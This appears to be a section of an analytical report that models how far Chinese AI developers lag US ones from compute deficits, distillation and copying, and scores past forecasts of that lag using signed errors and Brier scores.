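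The highest figure measures catch-up progress rather than progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute that later developers need to reach an old level, and it includes the gains from distillation. If the formula uses such a figure, e should be 1, or the saving counts twice. Catch-up progress of 60-fold then gives a lag of 4.8 months, close to the 5.3 months given by threefold progress with a separate threefold saving.

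The table shows how much the results depend on growth. All the lags are in months and start from a tenfold deficit.

| Yearly growth of compute × algorithms | Lag if e = 1 | Lag if e = 3 | Change if R rises to 25 | Change if the follower's compute rises 1.9-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 1 | 17.2 | 9.0 | +6.8 | −4.8 |
| 2.5 × 3 | 13.7 | 7.2 | +5.5 | −3.8 |
| 5 × 2 | 12.0 | 6.3 | +4.8 | −3.3 |
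| **5 × 3** | **10.2** | **5.3** | **+4.1** | **−2.8** |
| 5 × 10 | 7.1 | 3.7 | +2.8 | −2.0 |
| 5 × 50 | 5.0 | 2.6 | +2.0 | −1.4 |

In every row, a tenfold deficit causes a lag of less than a year and a half. But we can't infer the size of the catch-up saving from the observed lag alone, because it also depends on g. A seven-month lag implies a saving of about fourfold if g is 5, about twofold if g is 15, and none if g is 50.

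The size of the deficit is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72 percent of the AI compute deployed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, a ratio of about seven. The AI Futures Project put the ratio at five in 2024. But UBS analysts cited by Mint estimated that China's internet leaders had about a tenth of the capital spending of their US peers in 2025. A ratio of ten rather than five adds three months to China's lag.

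### What a change in compute does to the lag

If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, R stays constant and so does the lag. Epoch AI argues similarly, with little confidence, that the capability gap hasn't changed much because the compute gap probably hasn't either. The lag keeps growing only if R keeps growing. An increase in R from 10 to 25 would add about four months to the lag. If US compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese compute only threefold, R would rise by two thirds each year and the lag by a little over two months.

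A surprise in chip production has a limited effect for the same reason. Suppose Chinese-made chips provide 30 percent of a developer's usable compute, and output turns out to be four times the forecast:

0.7 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9

The signed error is 1.39 for chips but 0.64 for compute. Dividing 0.64 by ln(15) gives 0.24 years, so the lag is about three months shorter than forecast. The same chip forecast error would shorten the lag by about one month if domestic chips provided 10 percent of compute, and by four to five months if they provided 60 percent.

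An error of three months is proportionally larger when the lag is short. The signed error for the lag is 0.33 if the forecast was 10.2 months, but 0.76 if it was 5.3 months, which is larger than the error for compute.

Huawei made four times as many chips in 2025 as the US government forecast, but the extra chips shortened China's lag by less than three months, because developers also use chips from earlier years. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The 600,000 Ascends missing from the government's forecast were equivalent to at most 480,000 H100s. Without them China would have had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so they shortened the lag by little more than a month, even if developers could use every chip as soon as Huawei made it.

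For training, the effect is probably smaller still. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB300 chip has about five times the raw computing power of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but does eight to ten times as much work in a large training run. Relative to a GB300, then, an Ascend does only about half as much training work as its specifications suggest. With that correction, the surprise in the 30 percent example amounts to about two months instead of three.

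### Whether poorer developers innovate faster

Epoch AI examines three ways a developer with little compute could make up for it: inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods, and distilling their models. For each, it asks whether this developer gains more than one with more compute, since a technique that helps both equally leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to save compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky et al., 2026) found that after the October 2022 export controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on methods such as model compression and more efficient inference. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift. Most of these methods reduce the compute needed to adapt or run a finished model, so they do less to close a gap in training.

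DeepSeek has produced widely noticed innovations of its own. MLA reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and GRPO simplifies reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward.

Epoch AI still thinks richer developers probably innovate faster. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Richer companies also pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

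Some innovations are also worth more to a developer with more compute. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. These runs were billions of times smaller than today's largest, so nobody knows whether the advantage keeps growing at that rate.

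The AI Futures Project argues that a Chinese advantage in talent wouldn't make up for the country's shortage of chips. In its model, a thousandfold increase in the number of top researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers run out of compute to test their ideas. It concludes that a two- to fourfold advantage would barely matter. That may be too dismissive, because if each doubling of researchers sped up progress by the same proportion, those figures imply that four times as many would make progress nearly twice as fast.

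DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that exploratory research needs ideas and uses very few chips (The Low Down, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, 2026). According to the transcript, he also claimed a cost advantage because US developers have never been forced to learn how to save. Liang hasn't confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg hadn't verified it when Fortune (2026) carried its report on the leak. He could be right about early research even if confirming an idea at full scale takes a lot of compute. But the largest advances that Epoch AI lists, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

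### How much copying helps

Developers can copy a rival's advance, sometimes quickly. In 2021 a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seven months after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2. The team knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90, and Epoch AI estimates that it used half as much training compute. Just knowing that something is possible can help a developer decide where to spend its effort.

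Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed the same pattern. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times as high.

The formula already accounts for copying, because it assumes that followers know the same algorithms as the leader. If algorithms improve threefold a year and total growth is fifteenfold a year, each month of delay in learning about improvements adds about 0.4 months to the lag. A developer that always learned of new methods six months late would be about two and a half months further behind.

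Epoch AI doubts that copying alone could make up for a tenfold deficit. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated their need for research compute. US developers can copy Chinese methods just as easily, especially since Chinese developers publish so many of their models.

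### How much distillation helps

Distillation favors the follower because only a weaker developer gains much from a stronger one's outputs. It also takes little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with about 800,000 examples, or around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Epoch AI reports the distilled models' scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The parameters are those each model uses for every token.

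| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model, which uses about a fifth as many parameters as R1, kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent on GPQA. The smallest model did only slightly better on GPQA than the 25 percent it would get by guessing. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. An estimate of general capability from one benchmark can therefore be badly wrong.

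Distillation appears to save less compute when models are judged on broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with roughly a sixth of the compute. Its developers also made other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models may be distilled from its larger ones, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the small models do noticeably worse on some tests, such as those of factual recall.

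Chinese developers may have much more data than the R1 experiment used. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with its Claude models. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1.

Still, a follower can't distill a model that its developer keeps private, and it can't overtake the leader through distillation, because it would have no stronger model to learn from. The formula leaves out these limits, so it gives a lag of zero when e equals R and a Chinese lead when e is larger. A model trained only on another model's answers also lacks much of what reinforcement learning provides, so a developer still needs its own training tasks and the compute to run them.

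Epoch AI concludes that compute-poor developers probably can't make up for a tenfold deficit. It gives little weight to innovation and copying, and guesses that distillation narrows the gap several-fold. If distillation narrows the gap threefold, the formula gives a lag of five months. If it narrows the gap sixfold, the lag is a little over two months. If the US safeguards that reportedly slowed Z.AI and Moonshot in late 2026 eliminated a threefold reduction, the lag would eventually grow by about five months.

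### The case from DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Three Chinese developers seem to show that efficiency can make up for most of the missing compute. The most famous, DeepSeek, believes it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies with about a twentieth of their computing power, according to minutes of Liang's investor meeting described in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026).

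A twentyfold compute deficit with no catch-up saving gives a lag of 13 months, so any competent developer that kept up with published methods could be about that far behind without being remarkably efficient. On the ECI, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind, a shorter lag than the company's founder gave. An eight-and-a-half-month lag would take a roughly threefold catch-up saving.

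In the minutes, Liang attributes every difference between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. Many people took the opposite lesson from R1, that efficiency makes up for a lack of compute. Liang did have an interest in stressing compute to investors whose money would buy chips.

Kimi K3 is a harder case because it came closer to the frontier. Moonshot hasn't said how much data it used, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the amount that the Chinese delivery company Meituan reported for its own large model. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. The standard approximation multiplies six operations by the active parameters and the tokens:

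6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25

Cunningham's own figure is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10^25. According to the leaked minutes, the largest US models use about 800 billion parameters per token, nearly eight times as many as K3. If they train on about as much data as K3, they need about eight times the compute. K3's lag of 4.4 months at release would then imply an almost threefold saving. Every number here is uncertain, and the lag is shortest at release.

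GLM-5.3 is the best evidence against distillation as the main explanation. Z.AI said it built the model from the same base as GLM-5.2 and only extended post-training, with more tasks and compute. The model beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that a developer can't simply distill the environments in which a model practices tasks, or the systems that run them at scale. He thinks Z.AI is very skilled and probably uses compute more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic.

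Several of Lambert's other explanations have little to do with efficiency. Z.AI probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while US developers take months, so public comparisons make Chinese developers look closer to US developers than they are. GLM-5.3 probably has a narrower range of abilities than its US rivals, and Z.AI cares slightly more about public benchmarks. American data companies also sell training tasks to Chinese developers, possibly including the same tasks that US developers use. US developers can't prevent this form of copying by blocking suspicious accounts.

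Developers' statements are limited evidence of how much distillation helped Chinese models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3. Z.AI says it only scaled up post-training, but that doesn't rule out distillation, because post-training can use another model's outputs. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it accuses, and its accusations concern how much data they collected, not how much that data improved their models.

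The three cases are therefore compatible with Epoch AI's view that the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold. People who disagree about distillation may agree on the size of the saving but not on its source. US companies can take the saving away if most of it comes from access to US models, but better safeguards will change the lag very little if it comes from Chinese developers' own skill.

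### Research compute and users

The formula uses a developer's total compute, but only the part used for research and training improves the next model. Cunningham estimates that a final training run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. Serving users leaves less compute for both research and training. Mint reported that Justin Lin, who leads development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that just meeting demand consumed most of his team's resources, while US companies devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research.

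Suppose a US developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for research, while a Chinese developer has 10 and uses only 3 for research. The total deficit is tenfold, but the deficit in research compute is nearly 17-fold, which raises the lag from 10 months to more than 12.

This also makes extra chips more valuable than the formula suggests. If the Chinese developer's total compute rose from 10 units to 19 and its users still needed 7, its research compute would quadruple, from 3 to 12, and the lag would fall by six months instead of three. The true effect is probably smaller, because many users already faced slow responses and usage limits and would use some of the new capacity.

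A developer also doesn't necessarily get the extra chips. Chan told Congress that both limited capital and export controls hold back Chinese AI companies, particularly startups. A company that can't afford more chips gains nothing from a larger supply unless prices fall.

### Sudden advances

The formula assumes steady progress, but reasoning models brought a sudden jump. One estimate in Epoch AI's table puts their early gain at roughly tenfold on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH.

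A jump in effective compute temporarily shortens the lag if the follower copies it quickly. Say the follower is 10 months behind when the leader discovers a method worth a tenfold increase in compute. Four months later the follower adopts it, and its effective compute also rises tenfold, to slightly above the leader's level just before the discovery. The leader passed that level on the day of the discovery, so the lag is only four months, although the compute deficit is still tenfold. Over the next six months, the lag grows back to 10 months.

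R1 fits this pattern, since it appeared about four months after the first reasoning models. Its closeness to the frontier in January 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the compute deficit had stopped mattering. A forecaster who assumed the lag would stay that short would have been too optimistic about China even if Chinese compute had kept pace.

### One project or many

National totals matter less than the compute in a single project. The AI Futures Project put China's share of the world's AI compute at 15 percent, but in its scenario China pools two thirds of that, or 10 percent of the world total, in one national project. The leading US project has 15 to 20 percent of the world total, only 1.5 to 2 times as much, which the formula converts to a lag of two to three months. In the scenario, China is three to six months behind.

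In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas also thought China could gather enough chips to match the largest US training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and perhaps runs several times that size. But he thought a single frontier model might take millions of chips by 2030, more than China could assemble from imports, smuggling and its own factories.

The largest US sites have since grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 (projected to reach 141,000 in early 2028). That 18- or 19-fold deficit would delay China by about 13 months. But China may have larger clusters that Epoch AI hasn't found, and a developer can train for longer on a smaller cluster. Cunningham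 calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete K3's pretraining in about 49 days, while 50,000 Nvidia GB300s might take five.

Chinese AI companies showed little sign of pooling their resources by mid-2026. In the transcript published by The Low Down, Liang complains that China has far too many companies building basic models, which spreads resources thin, and he expects three or four serious competitors to remain. If the field narrows that much, China's lag could shrink by several months without any additional chips.

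### AI systems that do AI research

Automated research could make the same compute deficit a bigger disadvantage, because a developer with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers. Epoch AI thinks this benefit was perhaps noticeable but not decisive in early 2026, and that within a few years it could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

Suppose automated research speeds up the leader's algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year, while the follower's stays at threefold and none of the new methods leak. Both sides' physical compute still grows fivefold a year. After a year, the lag has risen only from 10.2 months to 10.8, so forecasters who watched only the lag would notice the change late. But the leader's advantage in effective compute has grown from tenfold to 33-fold, because the leader now makes much more progress each month.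 After two years, the lag is more than 14 months and the advantage is over a hundredfold.

The assumption that no new methods leak is extreme. If the follower learned every new method immediately, its lag would fall to about seven months, because the whole frontier would move faster while the ratio stayed the same. Chinese developers also hope to automate their own work. In the transcript, Liang says the main purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help its researchers build the one after it. Lambert adds that if these feedback loops need user data, companies that release their models sooner could gain an advantage.

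## How forecasts of Chinese AI models have fared

Forecasts of Chinese AI models have erred in both directions. Experts tended to overestimate China's lag until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and several have underestimated it since. Chip forecasts for 2025, by contrast, were about right or too low. Errors in chip forecasts are therefore a poor guide to errors in model forecasts, although too much faith in the export controls contributed to both.

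### "Two or three years" behind

In June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that the United States could regulate AI without handing the lead to China. They concluded that China trailed by "years, not months", after Chinese researchers told them that Chinese language models were "at least two or three years behind" American ones. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said the United States was ahead by "two or three years probably", according to Fortune (2024).

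The longest gap Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months. Even against that maximum, a forecast of two years is too long by a factor of 1.7, which is a signed error of +0.54. A forecast of three years has an error of +0.94. Against the average gap of seven months, the errors are +1.23 and +1.64.

Both figures describe the present, so they are estimates rather than predictions. Toner and her coauthors also wrote that China did not "appear poised to surge ahead", a prediction that has held. Their policy argument still holds, even though the number behind it had a large error.

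A figure of two or three years was plausible in 2023. Ding had measured how long Chinese developers took to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and reported a lag of one and a half to two years in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on Arena in May 2023, while the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A model with a 300-point lead wins about 85 percent of the votes against its rival. But GPT-3 belonged to an earlier generation, and a lead in points doesn't translate directly into years.

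Toner and her coauthors also judged Chinese AI by its early developers. The Beijing Academy of AI had advertised WuDao 2.0 with an inflated parameter count, and Baidu had launched its Ernie Bot with prerecorded examples. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which later led the field in China, were founded only in 2023.

Schmidt changed his mind after seeing new Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen. In CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he admits he was wrong and says of China's developers that "it looks like they've caught up or they're very close behind". He had earlier been too optimistic about China. In 2017 he expected the United States to lead for another five years and China then to catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). The American lead did last five years, but China still hadn't overtaken the United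 States nine years after his forecast.

According to *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019), conventional wisdom held that China was close to becoming the world leader in AI. Ding called this exaggerated, and he was right. Four years later, the same skepticism put him among those who underestimated China.

### Forecasts since late 2024

In December 2024, the Wall Street Journal's *China's AI Startups Are Gaining on U.S. Rivals* (Huang and Qu, 2024) reported that Chinese startups were catching up faster than many in the industry had expected. But it forecast that "the gap is poised to widen" because the startups lacked the best chips (quoted in Semafor, *China is catching up to US tech rivals*, 2024). Experts in The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* already considered the leading Chinese models equal to their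 American rivals.

The Journal's forecast has neither a measure nor a date, so whether it passes or fails depends on which ones are chosen. When DeepSeek released R1 the following month, the model lagged by about five weeks on a strict count using the ECI. Kimi K3, released a year and a half later, lagged by 4.4 months, so the gap had widened on that measure. On Arena, however, the American lead had shrunk to 2.7 percent by March 2026.

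After R1, some analysts expected China to catch up with the United States. In the spring of 2025, Lennart Heim of RAND wrote in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China would "likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year." He reasoned that a compute shortage limits how many models a country can develop and run more than it limits any single training run.

On the ECI, China came closest to the US on July 25, 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3. That was 2.2 points below xAI's Grok 4, and the error ranges of the two scores overlapped. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5. At the end of the year, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was 8.7 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Heim's forecast therefore failed on this measure, unless the brief near-tie in July counts. A Chinese model had already matched an American one on separate tests before he wrote. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a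 set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, but by the spring o1 was no longer the best US model.

The AI Futures Project was more cautious in *AI 2027*, a scenario that has China three to six months behind through 2028. Project members reported that many readers thought this underestimated China. The lag on the ECI averaged 6.3 months in the first eight months of 2026, slightly above the scenario's range. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines put the lag at 2.9 months in July, slightly below the range.

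That near miss is weak evidence about 2027 and 2028, because the forecast has come out almost right without the pooling of compute it relied on. In the scenario, China begins this pooling in a national project in 2026, but Chinese companies had shown little sign of it by the middle of the year.

Other claims from 2026 were further off. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* said the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to roughly two to three, and took this as evidence that restricting compute doesn't preserve a lead in models. The true gap on the ECI was more than twice the paper's estimate.

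The table scores these claims on the ECI.

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Outcome on the ECI | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner and colleagues | At least two or three years behind | At most 14 months | +0.54 or more |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | Probably two or three years behind | At most 14 months | +0.54 or more |
| December 2024 | Huang and Qu | Gap "poised to widen" | Depends on the starting date | None |
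| Spring 2025 | Heim | Likely match in 2025 | 8.7 points behind at year's end | Negative, no ratio |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project | Three to six months through 2028 | 6.3 months so far | −0.74 to −0.05, provisional |
| 2026 | Asia Society | Two to three months | 6.3 months | −1.15 to −0.74 |

Heim's forecast has no ratio because a match means a lag of zero, and the logarithm of zero doesn't exist.

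Most of these forecasters would have done better by simply repeating Epoch AI's seven-month average, which was already public in January 2026. As a forecast for the year, that average would have had an error of +0.11 by September.

### Questions with a resolved answer

Forecasting platforms avoid vague wording by fixing the measure and the date in advance. Their forecasts are probabilities, so readers can grade them with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

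| Would a Chinese model... | Crowd | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| rank in Arena's top three within 12 months of October 2024? | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| beat every Anthropic model on Arena at the end of March 2025? | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| beat every Google model on Arena at the end of March 2025? | 25% | No | 0.06 |

The top-three question comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), where 88 people took part. R1 settled it after three and a half months. Events with a probability of 30 percent should happen three times in ten, so this single case is only weak evidence that forecasters underestimated China again.

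The other two questions come from Metaculus, with 32 forecasters each. Metaculus (2025) opened and closed the Anthropic question on March 12, less than three weeks before it resolved, and did the same with the Google question. R1 had been out for seven weeks by then, so these forecasts needed little foresight. Metaculus gave the crowd a negative score on the Anthropic question. Under its scoring rule, that score corresponds to a forecast of about 41 percent, so the scored forecast may have been lower than the 65 percent displayed.

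The three crowds' forecasts, taken at face value, implied that about 1.2 of the three events would happen, and two did. China did slightly better than expected, but chance could easily explain the difference, and both events probably happened because of R1.

The Anthropic question would have had the opposite answer if it had used the ECI. In Epoch AI's December 2025 edition, R1 scores 139.3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 141.6, though the error ranges overlap here too. People preferred R1's answers to Claude's, but R1 did worse across the benchmarks.

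The yearly State of AI Report made a bolder prediction in 2025, that a Chinese lab would overtake the leading American labs on a major ranking. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* requires first place on a broad ranking, such as Arena's or Artificial Analysis's, so K3's lead in Arena's programming ranking wouldn't count. At the latest update, Chinese models had reached Arena's overall top five, but none had taken first place and held it. The prediction was due for grading in October 2026 and had probably failed.

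### Forecasts that are still open

scaling01 gives the earliest date. His trend line has a Chinese model matching Claude Mythos Preview around March 7, 2027, with a 90 percent band from December 28, 2026, to June 18, 2027. He fitted the line before reports that Moonshot's next flagship might not appear until the middle of 2027, so the result will also test how much the new restrictions on compute matter. If his lines are extended further, China overtakes on Artificial Analysis in late 2027, but the lines for the ECI never cross.

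In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in two to three years, so the forecast can't be fully assessed until 2028 or 2029. It is holding so far, as the ECI lag rose from 4.6 months when GLM-5.1 came out, the same week as the forecast, to 5.9 months on September 1. How much narrowing would count as "much" is debatable, however.

At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Alibaba's Justin Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "Below 20 percent", and called even 20 percent "very optimistic", according to Liu's *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who was also there, thought a Chinese company could lead the world in the same period, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions*. The two views are compatible,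 since something can be possible and still have a probability below 20 percent. Scored as 20 percent, Lin's forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.04 if no Chinese company leads by January 2031, and 0.64 if one does.

Some statements about 2028 can never be scored for accuracy. In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for that year, one in which the United States has a commanding lead and one in which China is neck and neck with it. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in Ding's ChinAI newsletter, criticizes the paper's assumptions, including that transformative AI is two years away. Anthropic uses the scenarios to argue for tighter controls on chips, and unless it attaches a probability to each, either outcome will be consistent with the paper.

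### Whether the errors have the same sign

The scored forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output have errors from −0.01 to +1.39, so none was meaningfully too high. Forecasts of Chinese AI models overestimated China in 2017 and 2019, underestimated it in 2023 and 2024, and mostly overestimated it again after R1.

The direction of forecasters' errors seems to follow recent news. Experts concluded that China was years behind after WuDao and Ernie Bot disappointed, and some concluded that it was about to draw level after R1 impressed them. Schmidt reached both conclusions within months. If this pattern continues, the next error will probably depend on what forecasters have just seen, so always adjusting forecasts in China's favor would make some of them worse.

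The sample is small, and the results depend partly on the choice of index. The three negative results from 2025 and 2026 rely on the ECI. On Artificial Analysis, the AI Futures Project's error is positive, at +0.04 to +0.73, so someone who prefers that index could argue that forecasters underestimate Chinese models. But Heim didn't underestimate them on that index, because he expected a match and Chinese models didn't lead there either.

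### Whether the same forecasters made both errors

Three of the forecasters also made claims about chips or compute.

| Forecaster | China's chips or compute | China's models |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and colleagues, 2023 | Slightly too low | Much too low |
| Heim, 2025 | About right | Too high |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Somewhat too high | Slightly too high |

Toner and her coauthors wrote that Chinese factories could only make chips "several generations behind" the best. SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips when they wrote this, and one appeared in a phone two months later. TSMC had reached 3 nm by then, two generations ahead, so "several" slightly exaggerated the gap.

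Heim counted about 3 million dies that TSMC had made for Huawei, close to the 2.9 million that SemiAnalysis reported months later. He put the American advantage in compute at roughly tenfold, between the sevenfold advantage implied by Epoch AI's figures and the roughly sixteenfold one in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. He knew about the stockpile that the US government's chip forecast seems to have missed, but he still overestimated how good China's models would be.

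The AI Futures Project expected China to keep about 15 percent of the world's AI chips through 2027. Epoch AI puts China's share of the compute deployed since 2022 at about 10 percent. The definitions differ, but the forecast was probably too high. The AI Futures Project also forecast that SMIC's production would not grow quickly enough to matter by 2027. That looks sound, since by Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's 2026 chips with SMIC dies add up to about 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

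Only Toner and her coauthors underestimated China on both chips and AI models. The forecasters at the Commerce Department, Mizuho, SemiAnalysis and the Council on Foreign Relations who made the chip forecasts for 2025 made none of the model forecasts scored here, so their errors can't show whether someone who misjudges China's chips tends to misjudge its models too.

### Chipmaking and model-building as things to forecast

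Forecasting chips requires different knowledge from forecasting models, because chipmaking and model-building skills spread in different ways. A chip factory depends on machines that only a few companies can build and on years of practice in running them. In China, SMIC makes nearly all the advanced processor dies and CXMT makes most of the memory, so an error about either company leads to an error about the country's chip production.

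China's AI models come from many more companies than its chips do. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American labs and a changing group of dozens in China. The ECI records support this, as Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai set all six Chinese records between January and mid-August 2026, and none of them set two in a row. DeepSeek's trouble with R2 therefore affected China's lag much less than similar trouble at SMIC would affect the country's chip supply.

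Methods also spread faster than manufacturing skill. According to the press article *Uncomfortably close*, Alibaba released QwQ, a reasoning model, less than three months after OpenAI released o1, and DeepSeek had previewed R1 a week before QwQ. Chinese developers have also disclosed the details of their own models, with some exceptions, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress.

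Nothing comparable has happened in lithography. Digital Watch, citing Reuters, reported that China's prototype EUV machine had not produced working chips by January 2026. Engineers can learn how such a machine works from published papers, but may still need a decade to make one reliable enough for a factory.

Copying also limits how far behind a follower can fall, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. It calls following closely "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. The term covers distillation, proven methods, shared training tasks and leaked ideas. A forecast that left out drafting but got everything else right would overestimate the gap, with an error of about +0.73. That is as large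 as many of the errors in the table above, and no chip data would have corrected it.

In 2023, Toner and her coauthors also described Chinese developers as riding in the slipstream, but took this as a sign of weakness. It was a weakness, but it also explains how Chinese developers could stay only months behind.

Forecasting errors also become clear sooner for models than for chips. A day after Moonshot announced K3, scaling01 published several guesses of its ECI score. His own was 156 to 157, another analyst's was 157 to 158, and his readers' was 158 to 159. Epoch AI later put K3 at 157.3, so the furthest guess missed by less than two points, or about a month and a half of progress at the frontier's usual pace. By contrast, analysts still disagree by a factor of two about Huawei's 2024 output.

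Forecasters of models can therefore correct themselves several times a year, while an error about a factory or a stockpile can persist until somebody takes a chip apart. But a single forecast about models can also become wrong quickly, because China's lag can change faster than a factory's output. K3 cut that lag by nearly three months in a day.

### Whether the errors have the same cause

One possible common cause of the errors in forecasting Chinese chips and AI models is that outsiders treated a missing input as a firm limit, and Chinese engineers found a way around it. Huawei designed a chip that could do without the fast memory it lacked. DeepSeek worked out the method behind reasoning models without access to OpenAI's notes. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI fellow, told The Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek's researchers "figured it out within a few months" and that many of his colleagues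 were surprised.

State effort could also improve both China's chips and its AI models. Chan (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, describes a program that runs from chips and data centers to models and applications. An analyst who underrates Beijing's ability to direct money and talent might therefore underestimate progress in all of these areas. Secrecy would add to the error. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* notes that the American and Chinese governments, and the companies under them, have no incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, so the true state of the competition rarely becomes clear until an event like the release of R1.

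However, the record doesn't fit the idea that forecasters generally underestimate Chinese engineers. If they did, the forecasts of 2017, 2019 and 2025 would also have been too low, and China would have overcome the limits that depend on EUV machines. Americans have also made the opposite mistake. Toner and her coauthors recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when US officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength.

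State effort explains less about models than about chips. Chan himself thinks Beijing's goal is to spread AI through the economy rather than to reach artificial general intelligence first, and a hedge-fund manager funded DeepSeek. Secrecy can hide weakness as easily as strength, so it makes forecasting errors larger without biasing them in one direction.

The unexpected chips Huawei made in 2025 could not have led to DeepSeek's unexpected R1 model. R1 came out in January 2025, before Huawei had made any of those chips, and DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on Nvidia chips.

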